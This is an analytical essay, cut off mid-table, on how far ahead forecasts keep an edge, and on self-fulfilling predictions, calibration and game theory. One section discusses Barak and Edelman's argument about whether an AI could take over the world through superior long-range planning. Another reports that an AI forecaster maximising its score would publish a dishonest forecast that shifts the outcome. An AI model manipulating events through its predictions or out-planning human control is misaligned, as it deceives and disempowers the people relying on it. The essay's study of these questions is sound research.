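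Suppose Ines and Paul both forecast a company's monthly sales, and R² measures the share of a baseline forecast's squared error that each removes. Both know this month's sales exactly. Ines's R² halves for every ten months she looks ahead, and Paul's halves for every five.

| Months ahead | Ines's R² | Paul's R² | Ines's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
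| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Ines is most accurate at the start, when she has no lead. Her lead grows for ten months, and at 20 months it is still almost as large as it was at five. If her only advantage were fresher sales figures, her lead would be largest in the first few months and then shrink as the figures became outdated.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a few striking successes or failures, and that a proper experiment would take at least ten years to give results. The evidence about forecasts a year or so ahead is much better.

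### How far ahead do economists see?

The company Consensus Economics regularly surveys professional forecasters in large economies, and the average of their forecasts is hard to beat. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) tested how far ahead this average contains any information, using up to 79 quarters of forecasts for the euro area and the G7 countries.

A forecast is uninformative if its mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the thing it predicts, because always forecasting the long-run average would then do at least as well. One test compares these two quantities. The other checks whether high forecasts tend to go with high outcomes. The tests were applied to the current quarter first, then to later quarters until a test no longer detected any information. The table gives the last quarter that passed, as a median across countries, with 0 for the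 current quarter.

| Forecast | Squared-error test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly growth of GDP | 1.5 | 2 |
| Quarterly growth of household consumption | 0.5 | 3 |
| Inflation over the past year | 3 | 3 |
| Quarterly change in short-term interest rates | 2 | 2 |

Inflation seems to be predictable further ahead than growth only because of how statisticians define it. Annual inflation three quarters from now is roughly the sum of four quarterly price changes, in the current quarter and the next three. The survey takes place in the last month of a quarter, when forecasters already know much of that quarter's price change. They could therefore beat the long-run average even if they knew nothing about the other three quarters. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) concludes that forecasts of quarterly inflation are probably useless even one quarter ahead.

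Some events are much easier to foresee than others. Japan raised its sales tax sharply during the period studied, and governments usually announce such changes well in advance. Breitung and Knüppel left the affected years out of their main results. When they included those years, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon in the data.

The tests may also miss weak predictive power. In one set of simulations, the forecasting model had some predictive power at least four quarters ahead, but the tests detected it in only 1–3% of runs and most often put the horizon at one quarter. Breitung and Knüppel also warn that a richer method might succeed where the survey fails.

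These horizons show when the average expert stops beating the baseline, but a better forecaster might beat it further ahead. An advisor that could forecast growth six quarters ahead would have its clearest lead over the professionals, whose forecasts are no better than the baseline at that range, but nobody has shown that such forecasts are possible.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

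Tetlock's original study of expert judgment covered forecasts of events one, three or five years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recall that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and to beat the historical frequency on changes of leader or policy and on economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened for specialists and non-specialists alike, at a rate that varied with the region, period and subject. They add that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

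They then scored some much longer-range forecasts that Tetlock had also collected. Forty-seven people, questioned in 1988 or 1997, had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The baseline in the table is how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known at the time. All the figures are Brier scores, so lower is better.

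| Subject | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts' lead over the non-experts showed no sign of fading. It was 0.01 at five years and 0.03 at both 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts had no lead at any horizon.

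Accuracy declines partly because the questions get harder at longer horizons. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so the outcomes are less certain and any forecaster's Brier score tends to be worse. Between 5 and 25 years, the baseline's score worsened by 0.08 on both subjects, while the experts' score worsened by only 0.03 on nuclear weapons but by 0.09 on borders. The experts' error on borders was a third lower than the baseline's at five years and about an eighth lower at 25.

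This is thin evidence for an advantage at a 25-year horizon. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers across the two subjects were zero. Every correct warning concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. The experts' lead is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, and many overlap. For example, Pakistan's 1998 tests count as a success for several forecasts.

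Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They also checked how much the result depends on luck. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' lead would have been slightly larger. But the experts thought nuclear war less likely than the non-experts did. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have had a worse Brier score on that question, 0.85 against 0.73 for non-experts.

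The forecasts of nuclear war also show a difference of opinion disappearing with distance:

| Chance of nuclear war within | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Two groups that give the same probability get the same score whatever happens. By the 50-year horizon, the experts' special knowledge made almost no difference to their average forecast, so as a group they could have almost no advantage, even if they understood the subject much better.

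### Why an edge can outlast precise prediction

The nuclear experts did not need to know what would happen in any particular year. Tetlock and colleagues compare them to structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say which houses are most at risk. If the chance of an event is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

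1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk of 1% a year therefore adds up to 63% over a century.

Suppose half the countries on a list have a 4% chance each year of building a bomb and the other half have a 0.2% chance. An expert knows which countries are in which half. A generalist knows only the two rates, so gives every country the average of the two probabilities. The generalist's forecast for each country is then off by half the difference between the two probabilities, and the expert's expected lead in Brier score is the square of that error.

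| Years ahead | Chance for a high-risk country | Chance for a low-risk country | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 1% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 34% | 2% | 0.025 |
| 25 | 64% | 5% | 0.087 |
| 100 | 98% | 18% | 0.161 |
| 500 | 100% | 63% | 0.034 |

The expert's lead is ten times larger at 25 years than at five, because small differences in yearly risk add up over time. The lead peaks after about 78 years, when about 96% of the high-risk countries but only 14% of the low-risk ones have built a bomb, and then shrinks as the low-risk countries catch up. In reality, yearly risks change with governments and alliances, so the expert's knowledge would go out of date and the lead would peak much sooner.

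Explaining a good set of forecasts, one of the 1997 forecasters wrote that many states could build a bomb but strong pressures held most of them back. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, North Korea was five to ten years away, and Israel and the United States would make it hard for countries in the Middle East to build one. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. The forecast relied on capabilities and rivalries that change slowly. Predicting which country's nuclear programme would be in the news the next month might well have been harder.

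Physical constraints can make the distant future easier to foresee too. Everyone who will be 40 in 2050 has already been born, so demographers can estimate their number fairly well, although migration and early deaths leave some doubt. But a trend that is easy to foresee may give nobody an edge. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's results, points out that population projections already guide decisions about taxes and the retirement age. A superhuman advisor could add little to a number that every government has. A forecaster can have a long-range edge only if the future depends on something lasting that rivals have failed to notice or understand.

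### Would a long-range planner gain much?

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that superior intelligence brings little advantage in long-range strategy. Their target was the fear that an AI could take control of the world by out-planning everyone in it. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. The further ahead a forecaster looks, the more uncertainty remains that no amount of skill can remove.
2. Many real systems are close to chaotic. Past some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb.
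3. Extra skill at processing information therefore pays less and less as the horizon lengthens.
4. AI's main advantage over people is that kind of skill, so AI will excel at work that others can judge on its merits soon after it is done, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.
5. People will be able to use AI systems built for such short-range work.
6. An AI that makes long-range plans would therefore have to compete with people who have short-range AI to help them, and it would have no decisive advantage over them.

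Barak and Edelman illustrate the last step with two companies. The first has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisors, and the second is run entirely by AI. An AI advisor in the first company might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could understand the reason and check the result. The AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could summarize, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only to a player who has examined an enormous number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work, and they doubt that a board would trust one blindly.

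They seem right about strategies that need a long chain of exact predictions, but a long-range plan can be much simpler. In 1997, a government that expected Pakistan to test a nuclear weapon within ten years could have prepared for it without predicting the date or anyone's next move.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Skill gives a forecaster no advantage once nobody can beat the baseline, but before then the advantage may grow with the horizon, as Ines's did. In Barak and Edelman's own diagram, which is a sketch and not a plot of data, the skill needed for the best possible forecast likewise rises with the horizon until the system becomes unpredictable. They also cite Tetlock's advice to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most. Their conclusion therefore depends on most strategic questions being harder than that. Predicting quarterly growth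 a year ahead may well be that hard, but predicting the spread of nuclear weapons apparently was not, even 25 years ahead.

AI Impacts replies that measuring the horizon only in years ignores how chaotic or complex the system is. It also disputes that rules of thumb let everyone forecast equally well, because finding the best ones and knowing when to apply them is itself a hard intellectual task. On this view, chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence but not to near zero, and people do many things badly that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

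A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects instead that an AI would need only one long-range plan with a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. They don't need to show that much, because the AI would also have to recognize the plan in advance. But the objection does show that diminishing returns on average don't rule out an occasional large gain.

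The fifth step can support the conclusion even if long-range skill is valuable. If a person can follow the reasons for an AI's strategy, a human with an equally good advisor could adopt the same strategy. But that advisor would need long-range foresight as well as the ability to help with engineering and software, so the outcome would depend on who had access to the best advisor.

### What Swedish intelligence tests show

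Barak and Edelman support their argument with the test scores of Swedish men. The Swedish military used to test nearly all men at about 18, and *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the results to the men's later occupations. Cognitive scores run from 1 to 9, where 5 is average and each point is half a standard deviation.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score |
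|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |

Executives and politicians, whose decisions Barak and Edelman regard as longer-range, score lower than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

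In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 26,000 Swedish chief executives and found that the median head of a large company was only in the top 17% for cognitive ability. For each of these executives, more than a hundred other men in management had a better combination of cognitive ability, personality and height.

But in the same data, scores rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7 in the table. Adams and colleagues found that the heads of much larger companies, with assets of more than $1.3 billion, scored roughly the same as doctors, lawyers and engineers, or only slightly lower. The head of a large company presumably makes decisions with longer horizons than the head of a firm with 15 employees, so if thinking ability mattered less at long range, we might expect scores to fall with company size.

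Average scores also reflect who gets the job. Adams and colleagues estimate that the psychologists' rating of a man's personality has nearly twice the weight of his cognitive score in predicting whether he becomes a chief executive. Height is also a predictor, with an extra centimetre counting about as much as 0.9 IQ points. There is no reason to think that height improves foresight, so these figures can't directly measure what the work requires.

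AI Impacts suggests that a trade-off with other abilities, such as charisma, could explain the pattern. A company that wants someone both clever and charismatic will usually have to accept a little less of each. The scores fit this explanation. Dal Bó and colleagues report that academic economists and political scientists have some of the lowest leadership ratings among the elite occupations, and that, compared with them, executives and politicians do better on leadership than on cognition. We can therefore learn little from the Swedish data about how the value of intelligence changes with the horizon. The data also cover only the range of human ability, and a perfect reasoner would be far outside that range.

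### Long tasks and long forecasts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. It found this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR calls this length a time horizon, but it measures how much work a system can do, not how far ahead the system can forecast.

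The time a task takes can be very different from how far ahead it requires someone to forecast. A programmer on a 27-hour task can run the program, see what fails and correct it, so they don't need to foresee every problem at the start. The nuclear experts spent about a minute on each country to forecast its next 25 years. If METR's trend continued, AI would be able by late 2028 to complete projects that take a person a full working year, but that wouldn't mean it could forecast economic growth a year ahead.

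Being able to work on a task for weeks may still help a system forecast. It could read more documents, build better models and check its own reasoning, which should bring it closer to the best forecast the available evidence allows. On some questions that would make little difference, because the evidence is of little use for forecasting more than a quarter or two ahead. The gain should be greatest on questions where useful evidence exists but takes a lot of work to find, such as which governments have the means and the motive to build a nuclear bomb.

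## Can a prediction stay true once people act on it?

The experts who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons gave their answers to a psychologist, so their forecasts probably had no influence on which countries built a bomb. A trusted advisor whose forecasts everyone read could have far more influence. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) contrasts Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can change, with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, which makes the rumour true within two days.

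Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A prediction is self-defeating if people's response to it makes it false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes self-fulfilling beliefs from ordinary correct ones by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different result. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, gives her harder work and sees her do well. If the pupil would have done just as well under a teacher who thought her mediocre, the first teacher's belief was accurate rather than self-fulfilling.

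People rarely see what would have happened if they had believed something else, so someone whose prediction came true because people believed it can cite the outcome as proof of being right. An influential advisor's good record might therefore reflect either foresight or people making its forecasts come true by acting on them. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by experiment, for example by telling teachers that some randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential. An advisor's owner could similarly withhold some forecasts at random and compare the results.

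In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public forecasts of the economy are impossible, because any forecast that people widely accept sets off reactions that make it fail. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) quotes the historian Walter Friedman's account. Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is doing the same. The chain of guesses never ends, and Morgenstern thought that adding more people made the problem worse. Ludwig von Mises gives a simpler case in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will end in a crash in December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

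But reactions can also make a forecast come true. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986) retell a story about the Harvard Economic Service, whose methods Morgenstern had criticized. In the summer of 1929, an assistant noticed that the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, saw no other sign of a downturn and feared that a gloomy forecast would do harm, so he kept it out of the published report. Fair and colleagues find only mild support for the story in the service's data. Crum's fear was the reverse of Morgenstern's, because publishing a forecast of a slump might have helped to cause one.

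### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers in 1954 replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. One was by Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls. The other was Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which used a model of the market for a commodity. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up their shared idea in one equation. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is what happens after people have heard it, the forecaster needs a P for which

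P = R(P)

Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Both papers relied on a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a fixed point exists under certain conditions. For a single number, such as a candidate's share of the vote, the proof is short:

1. The share must lie between 0 and 1.
2. If the forecast is 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast.
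3. If the forecast is 1, the result cannot be higher than the forecast.
4. Suppose R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then, as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the result cannot go from above it to below it without equalling it somewhere.

Suppose some voters like to back a winner, so that announcing a predicted vote share of p produces a result of 0.40 + 0.3p. The prediction comes true at the fixed point, where p = 0.40 + 0.3p, which gives 0.40/0.7, or about 57%. If voters instead sympathize with the underdog and the result is 0.7 − 0.4p, the fixed point is 0.7/1.4, or 50%. Both kinds of voter may exist, though Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

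A forecaster who didn't know these formulas could find the fixed points by publishing a series of polls. In the table, each poll reports how people would vote after hearing the previous one.

| Poll | Voters who back a winner | Voters who back the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 56.7% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 49.7% |

The polls converge on the fixed point because a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by less than a point. If it moved the result by more than a point, the polls would get further and further from the fixed point, even though one still existed.

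The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to calculate it, a forecaster has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes how far they will believe the forecast. If the forecaster announces 57% to the voters who back a winner, but fewer of them believe it than expected, the candidate will get less than 57%. For example, if the true response to an announced share p is 0.40 + 0.2p, the candidate gets only 51%. A new advisor with no experience of how people respond to its forecasts could make this error even if its reasoning were perfect.

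Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, and that publishing it adds little further difficulty. Palacio-Vera finds that this depends on the audience. He distinguishes hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from trackers, who do what they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group of only trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public prediction even when no correct private one is possible, because the announcement determines what people do.

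### When no forecast can be right

Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, objects that elections can easily break this condition, because a forecast names a different winner once it passes 50%. Some people may vote for a candidate to show support without wanting her to win, and switch if they hear that she will. Suppose she would get 54% of the vote if nobody switched, and these voters are 6% of the electorate. A forecast above 50% produces a result of 48%, and any other forecast produces 54%, so every exact forecast is wrong. If these voters were only 3% of the electorate, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

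In a large electorate, the jump is probably less sharp than this. Some voters would switch after hearing 49% and others only at 53%, and a steep but continuous response has a fixed point, a forecast that stays true once published. A vaguer forecast, such as "between 48% and 54%", would be right whatever people did, but it would not predict the winner.

Economies can lack a fixed point too. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the 1954 work to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. It found that a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless it used only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy was otherwise well behaved. This suggests that an advisor could not count on solving the problem by using more data than anyone else, though it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real economies.

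### A box that does the opposite

The simplest audience with no fixed point does the opposite of whatever it hears. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build and needs no randomness.

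Suppose a perfect advisor knows exactly how the box works but must enter its prediction of which light will flash. Whether it enters red or green, the other light flashes. More data and faster calculation would not help, because the prediction itself helps determine which light flashes.

This is compatible with determinism. If the past fixes the future, one particular light will flash, but it doesn't follow that a predictor, even an intelligence like Laplace's, can enter the correct prediction into a box that reacts to the entry. The box can make a prediction false only if someone enters the prediction into it. A bystander who knows that the advisor is about to enter green can correctly predict red, as long as the bystander doesn't enter that prediction. The advisor could even write "I will enter green, and red will flash" on a piece of paper and be right.

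Ismael also doubts that any predictor inside the universe could know everything Laplace's intelligence knows. Nothing travels faster than light, so some influences that will reach us by tomorrow come from places too distant for anyone here to have observed yet.

An owner who only wants the box to flash a particular light can still make it do so. The advisor knows that entering either color makes the other one flash, so someone who wants green can enter red.

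Scriven describes a person who is harder to predict than the box. She would rather prove the predictor wrong than get any particular option, she knows all the information that the predictor has about her, and she can work out everything it implies. The argument that nobody can predict her choice from that information runs as follows:

1. Suppose the information implies that she will choose option A.
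2. She has the same information, so she can work out that the predictor expects A.
3. She wants to falsify the prediction, so she chooses something else.
4. The information therefore implied something false. If all of it is true, it cannot imply any particular choice.

Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help if she can work it out for herself, but to do that she has to match the predictor in both information and reasoning, which would be hard against a superhuman advisor. An advisor that reasons much better than she does, or that has a source she doesn't know about, could make a correct prediction and keep it secret. Scriven accepts that secret data can make her predictable while it remains secret. If she suspects she is outmatched, she can choose at random, which requires no knowledge of the predictor.

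### How to stay calibrated against any opponent

A forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run even against an opponent who knows the forecasting method and chooses outcomes to spoil the record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) credits Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) with pioneering methods that achieve this on any sequence of outcomes. The forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, and the opponent has to choose the outcome before seeing the forecast.

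A simple version of such a method works like this:

1. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a record of how often the event has followed each one.
2. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and a forecast of 100% can never have been too low. Somewhere between them there must be either a forecast whose record is exactly right (or blank), or two neighbours, such as 40% and 50%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.
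3. If a record is exactly right or blank, the forecaster uses that forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster tosses a suitably weighted coin to choose between the two neighbours.
4. If the opponent makes the event happen, this improves the record for 50% if the coin chose 50%, but worsens the record for 40% if it chose 40%. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The opponent doesn't know how the coin fell, so on average the damage and the repair nearly cancel.

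After enough rounds, the forecasts are calibrated to within about the width of a step, and smaller steps give closer calibration. The forecaster can achieve this without knowing anything about the event, so calibration alone proves little about what a forecaster knows.

The box is a tougher opponent because it reacts to the forecast the coin selects. Suppose the advisor must now enter a percentage chance of green, and the box flashes red if the number is 50% or more and green otherwise. The advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. Rounded to the nearest whole number, both forecasts are 50%, and they look calibrated because green flashes half the time in the long run. But anyone who checks the two forecasts separately will notice that green always follows 49.9% and never follows 50.1%.

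Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however those predictions influence the outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call such reflexive predictions performative. The result requires only that the outcomes stay within a fixed range and that the forecaster can publish predictions and observe what follows. The outcomes can respond discontinuously, and in ways the forecaster doesn't know in advance. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the calibration error. The forecaster can also choose further tests for the predictions to pass, such as being calibrated separately for the old and the young.

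This answers Morgenstern if a correct forecast means a calibrated one. But Perdomo also shows that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a restaurant critic is so influential that a new restaurant's true chance of surviving the year becomes whatever she says it is. She gives every restaurant 50%. Half of them survive, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her R² is 0 and her Brier score is 0.25. If she had given half the restaurants 100% and the rest 0%, every forecast would have come true, and her Brier score would have been a perfect 0.

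Her record would not reveal this. If each restaurant really has a 50% chance, no other forecast would be expected to score better. Researchers call such a forecast performatively stable. Performative stability does not account for how different forecasts would have produced a different world.

### Choosing between true forecasts

The critic can make almost any future come true by announcing it. Ismael describes an extreme case in which someone asks an oracle what answer it is about to display. Any answer it gives will be correct, so the evidence doesn't constrain it, and it can choose the answer whose effects it prefers.

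A more realistic case comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The true chance then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

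The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these is a fixed point. An advisor that takes no other action can therefore make the bank fairly safe or a run likely by choosing which true forecast to publish.

The Brier score rewards accuracy, and it keeps the advisor honest when a forecast cannot affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that neither it nor any similar rule does so in general when the forecast can affect the event. The table gives the expected Brier score for several forecasts about the bank, calculated from their formula. Lower scores are better.

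| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI that cared only about its score would announce that a run was certain. That forecast would overstate the danger by about five percentage points and make a run more likely than any honest forecast would. If the AI had to choose an honest forecast, 10% and 90% would score equally well.

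Dishonesty pays because the forecast now affects both parts of the expected score, the event's own uncertainty and the penalty for inaccuracy:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The forecaster can reduce the first part by pushing the event closer to certainty. At a fixed point, the penalty for a slight inaccuracy is tiny, so a small push in the right direction nearly always benefits the forecaster.

The same thing happens when there is only one fixed point. If announcing a chance of p makes the true chance 0.40 + 0.3p, the honest forecast is again about 57%, but announcing 62.5% gets the best expected score, even though it makes the true chance 58.75%. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5–10% were common. They also designed scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, if the forecast has limited influence and the question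 has only two possible outcomes. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

Another approach is to change how the advisor chooses its forecasts. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle that tries to match the true chance of an event but not to change it. They show that it can settle only on fixed points, and suggest that training on historical data might produce such an oracle, since no forecast can change the past. Prediction markets should also settle close to a fixed point if every trader is too small to influence the outcome.

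These methods make the forecast honest, but not necessarily the one people would want. If the newspaper kept replacing its forecast with the chance that resulted from publishing it, a first forecast of 55% would drift down towards 10%, and one of 65% up towards 90%. Something similar can happen when people use forecasts of one another's behaviour. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster study players who all base their moves on the same public, approximately calibrated forecasts. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, some much worse for everyone than others.

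Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracle would predict only things it cannot influence. That would rule out many of the questions an owner most wants to ask, including nearly every question about what rivals will do after hearing the answer.

### Private advice and visible actions

Even a private prediction can provoke a reaction once someone acts on it. In an example from Scriven, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The agent hasn't announced a prediction, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident. He may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

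Suppose the insurer makes money only on drivers whose chance of a serious accident is below 15%. An advisor puts this driver's chance at 20%, the insurer refuses him, and he then drives more carefully, which lowers his chance to 12%. The forecast now looks too high, and the refusal looks like a mistake. But if the insurer had accepted him, he would have kept driving as before, and his chance would have stayed at 20%.

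The insurer therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one for each action. "20% if you accept him, 12% if you refuse" can be correct, though no single number describes the risk under both decisions. An advisor that advises privately has to predict how people will react to each action its owner might take, then recommend the action with the best result. It doesn't have to find a forecast that would stay true once published.

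People also usually learn less from an action than they would from a published forecast. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer thinks he is a bad risk, but not whether the forecast was 16% or 60%. Some actions are over before anyone can respond. An investor who privately expects a crash in December can sell in May, and other people's reactions matter to the investor only if they begin before the sale is complete.

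An enemy can learn more from repeated actions than from a single one. If an army keeps turning up where its enemy is about to attack, the enemy will suspect that someone is predicting its moves, and may start choosing its targets at random. Scriven therefore advises a predictor with secret data to save it for a use that would bring a very large gain. Suppose each use gains 1 unit but carries a 25% chance that the enemy will notice and put a stop to it. After four uses, the chance that the data still work is only 32%. If the owner expects an opportunity worth 10 units, using the data four times beforehand would gain 2.7 units on average but reduce the expected value of that opportunity by 6.8. Saving the data is less attractive if the opportunity may never come, or if the enemy is likely to change its habits anyway.

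## What can a perfect predictor win against an opponent who randomizes?

An army that suspects its enemy is predicting its attacks can choose its targets at random. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how much a perfect predictor could still win.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then both reveal their pennies. If the pennies match, the first player wins 1 from the second. If they differ, the second wins 1 from the first. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

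Suppose the second player, Vera, always shows heads. A predictor who knows this also shows heads and wins 1 every round. Vera can protect herself with a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities. Let r be her probability of showing heads. If r is above one half, a predictor who knows r does best to show heads every time, which wins with probability r and loses with probability 1 − r, for an average of 2r − 1. If r is below one half, the predictor shows tails and wins 1 − 2r. Either way, Vera's average loss per round is

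|2r − 1|

| Vera's chance of showing heads | Her average loss per round |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.00 |

When Vera randomizes at 50%, the predictor gains nothing from knowing her strategy exactly. Vera doesn't need to know anything about the predictor, including how intelligent it is.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a balance point of this kind. Let p and q be the two players' mixed strategies and U(p, q) the first player's average winnings. The minimax theorem states that

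max over p of [min over q of U(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of U(p, q)]

On the left, the first player chooses odds, and the second player learns them before replying. On the right, the second player chooses first. The two sides are equal, so a player who chooses the best odds loses nothing by revealing them. This common number is the value of the game, the average payoff each player can guarantee whatever the other does. Even a perfect predictor can't win more than this on average from an opponent who plays the best mix, as long as the predictor knows only the odds.

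### One guard and two targets

The value of matching pennies is zero, but many games favour one side. Suppose one guard has to protect two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker chooses one target and gains its full worth if the guard is at the other, and nothing otherwise.

Let g be the chance that the guard covers the larger target. An attack on the larger target gains 3(1 − g) on average, and an attack on the smaller one gains g. The attacker will choose whichever is greater, so the guard does best to make them equal:

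3(1 − g) = g

This gives g = 3/4, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average from either target. The guard can produce these odds by tossing two coins and covering the smaller target only if both land heads.

Randomizing helps the guard, because an attacker who knew that the guard always covered the larger target would gain 1 every time. But it can't reduce the guard's average loss below 0.75, because an attacker who knows nothing about the guard can secure that average by attacking the larger target a quarter of the time.

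### Knowing the odds, the mechanism or the draw

A predictor may know an opponent's odds, the mechanism that produces the choices, or the actual choice this time. The minimax cap applies only if the predictor doesn't know the actual choice.

If the attacker can foresee the draw, it always attacks the unguarded target. It gains 1 when the guard covers the larger target and 3 when the guard covers the smaller one, for an average of

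g + 3(1 − g) = 3 − 2g

The guard now does best to make g as large as possible and always cover the larger target.

| What the attacker knows | Chance that the guard covers the larger target | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|---|
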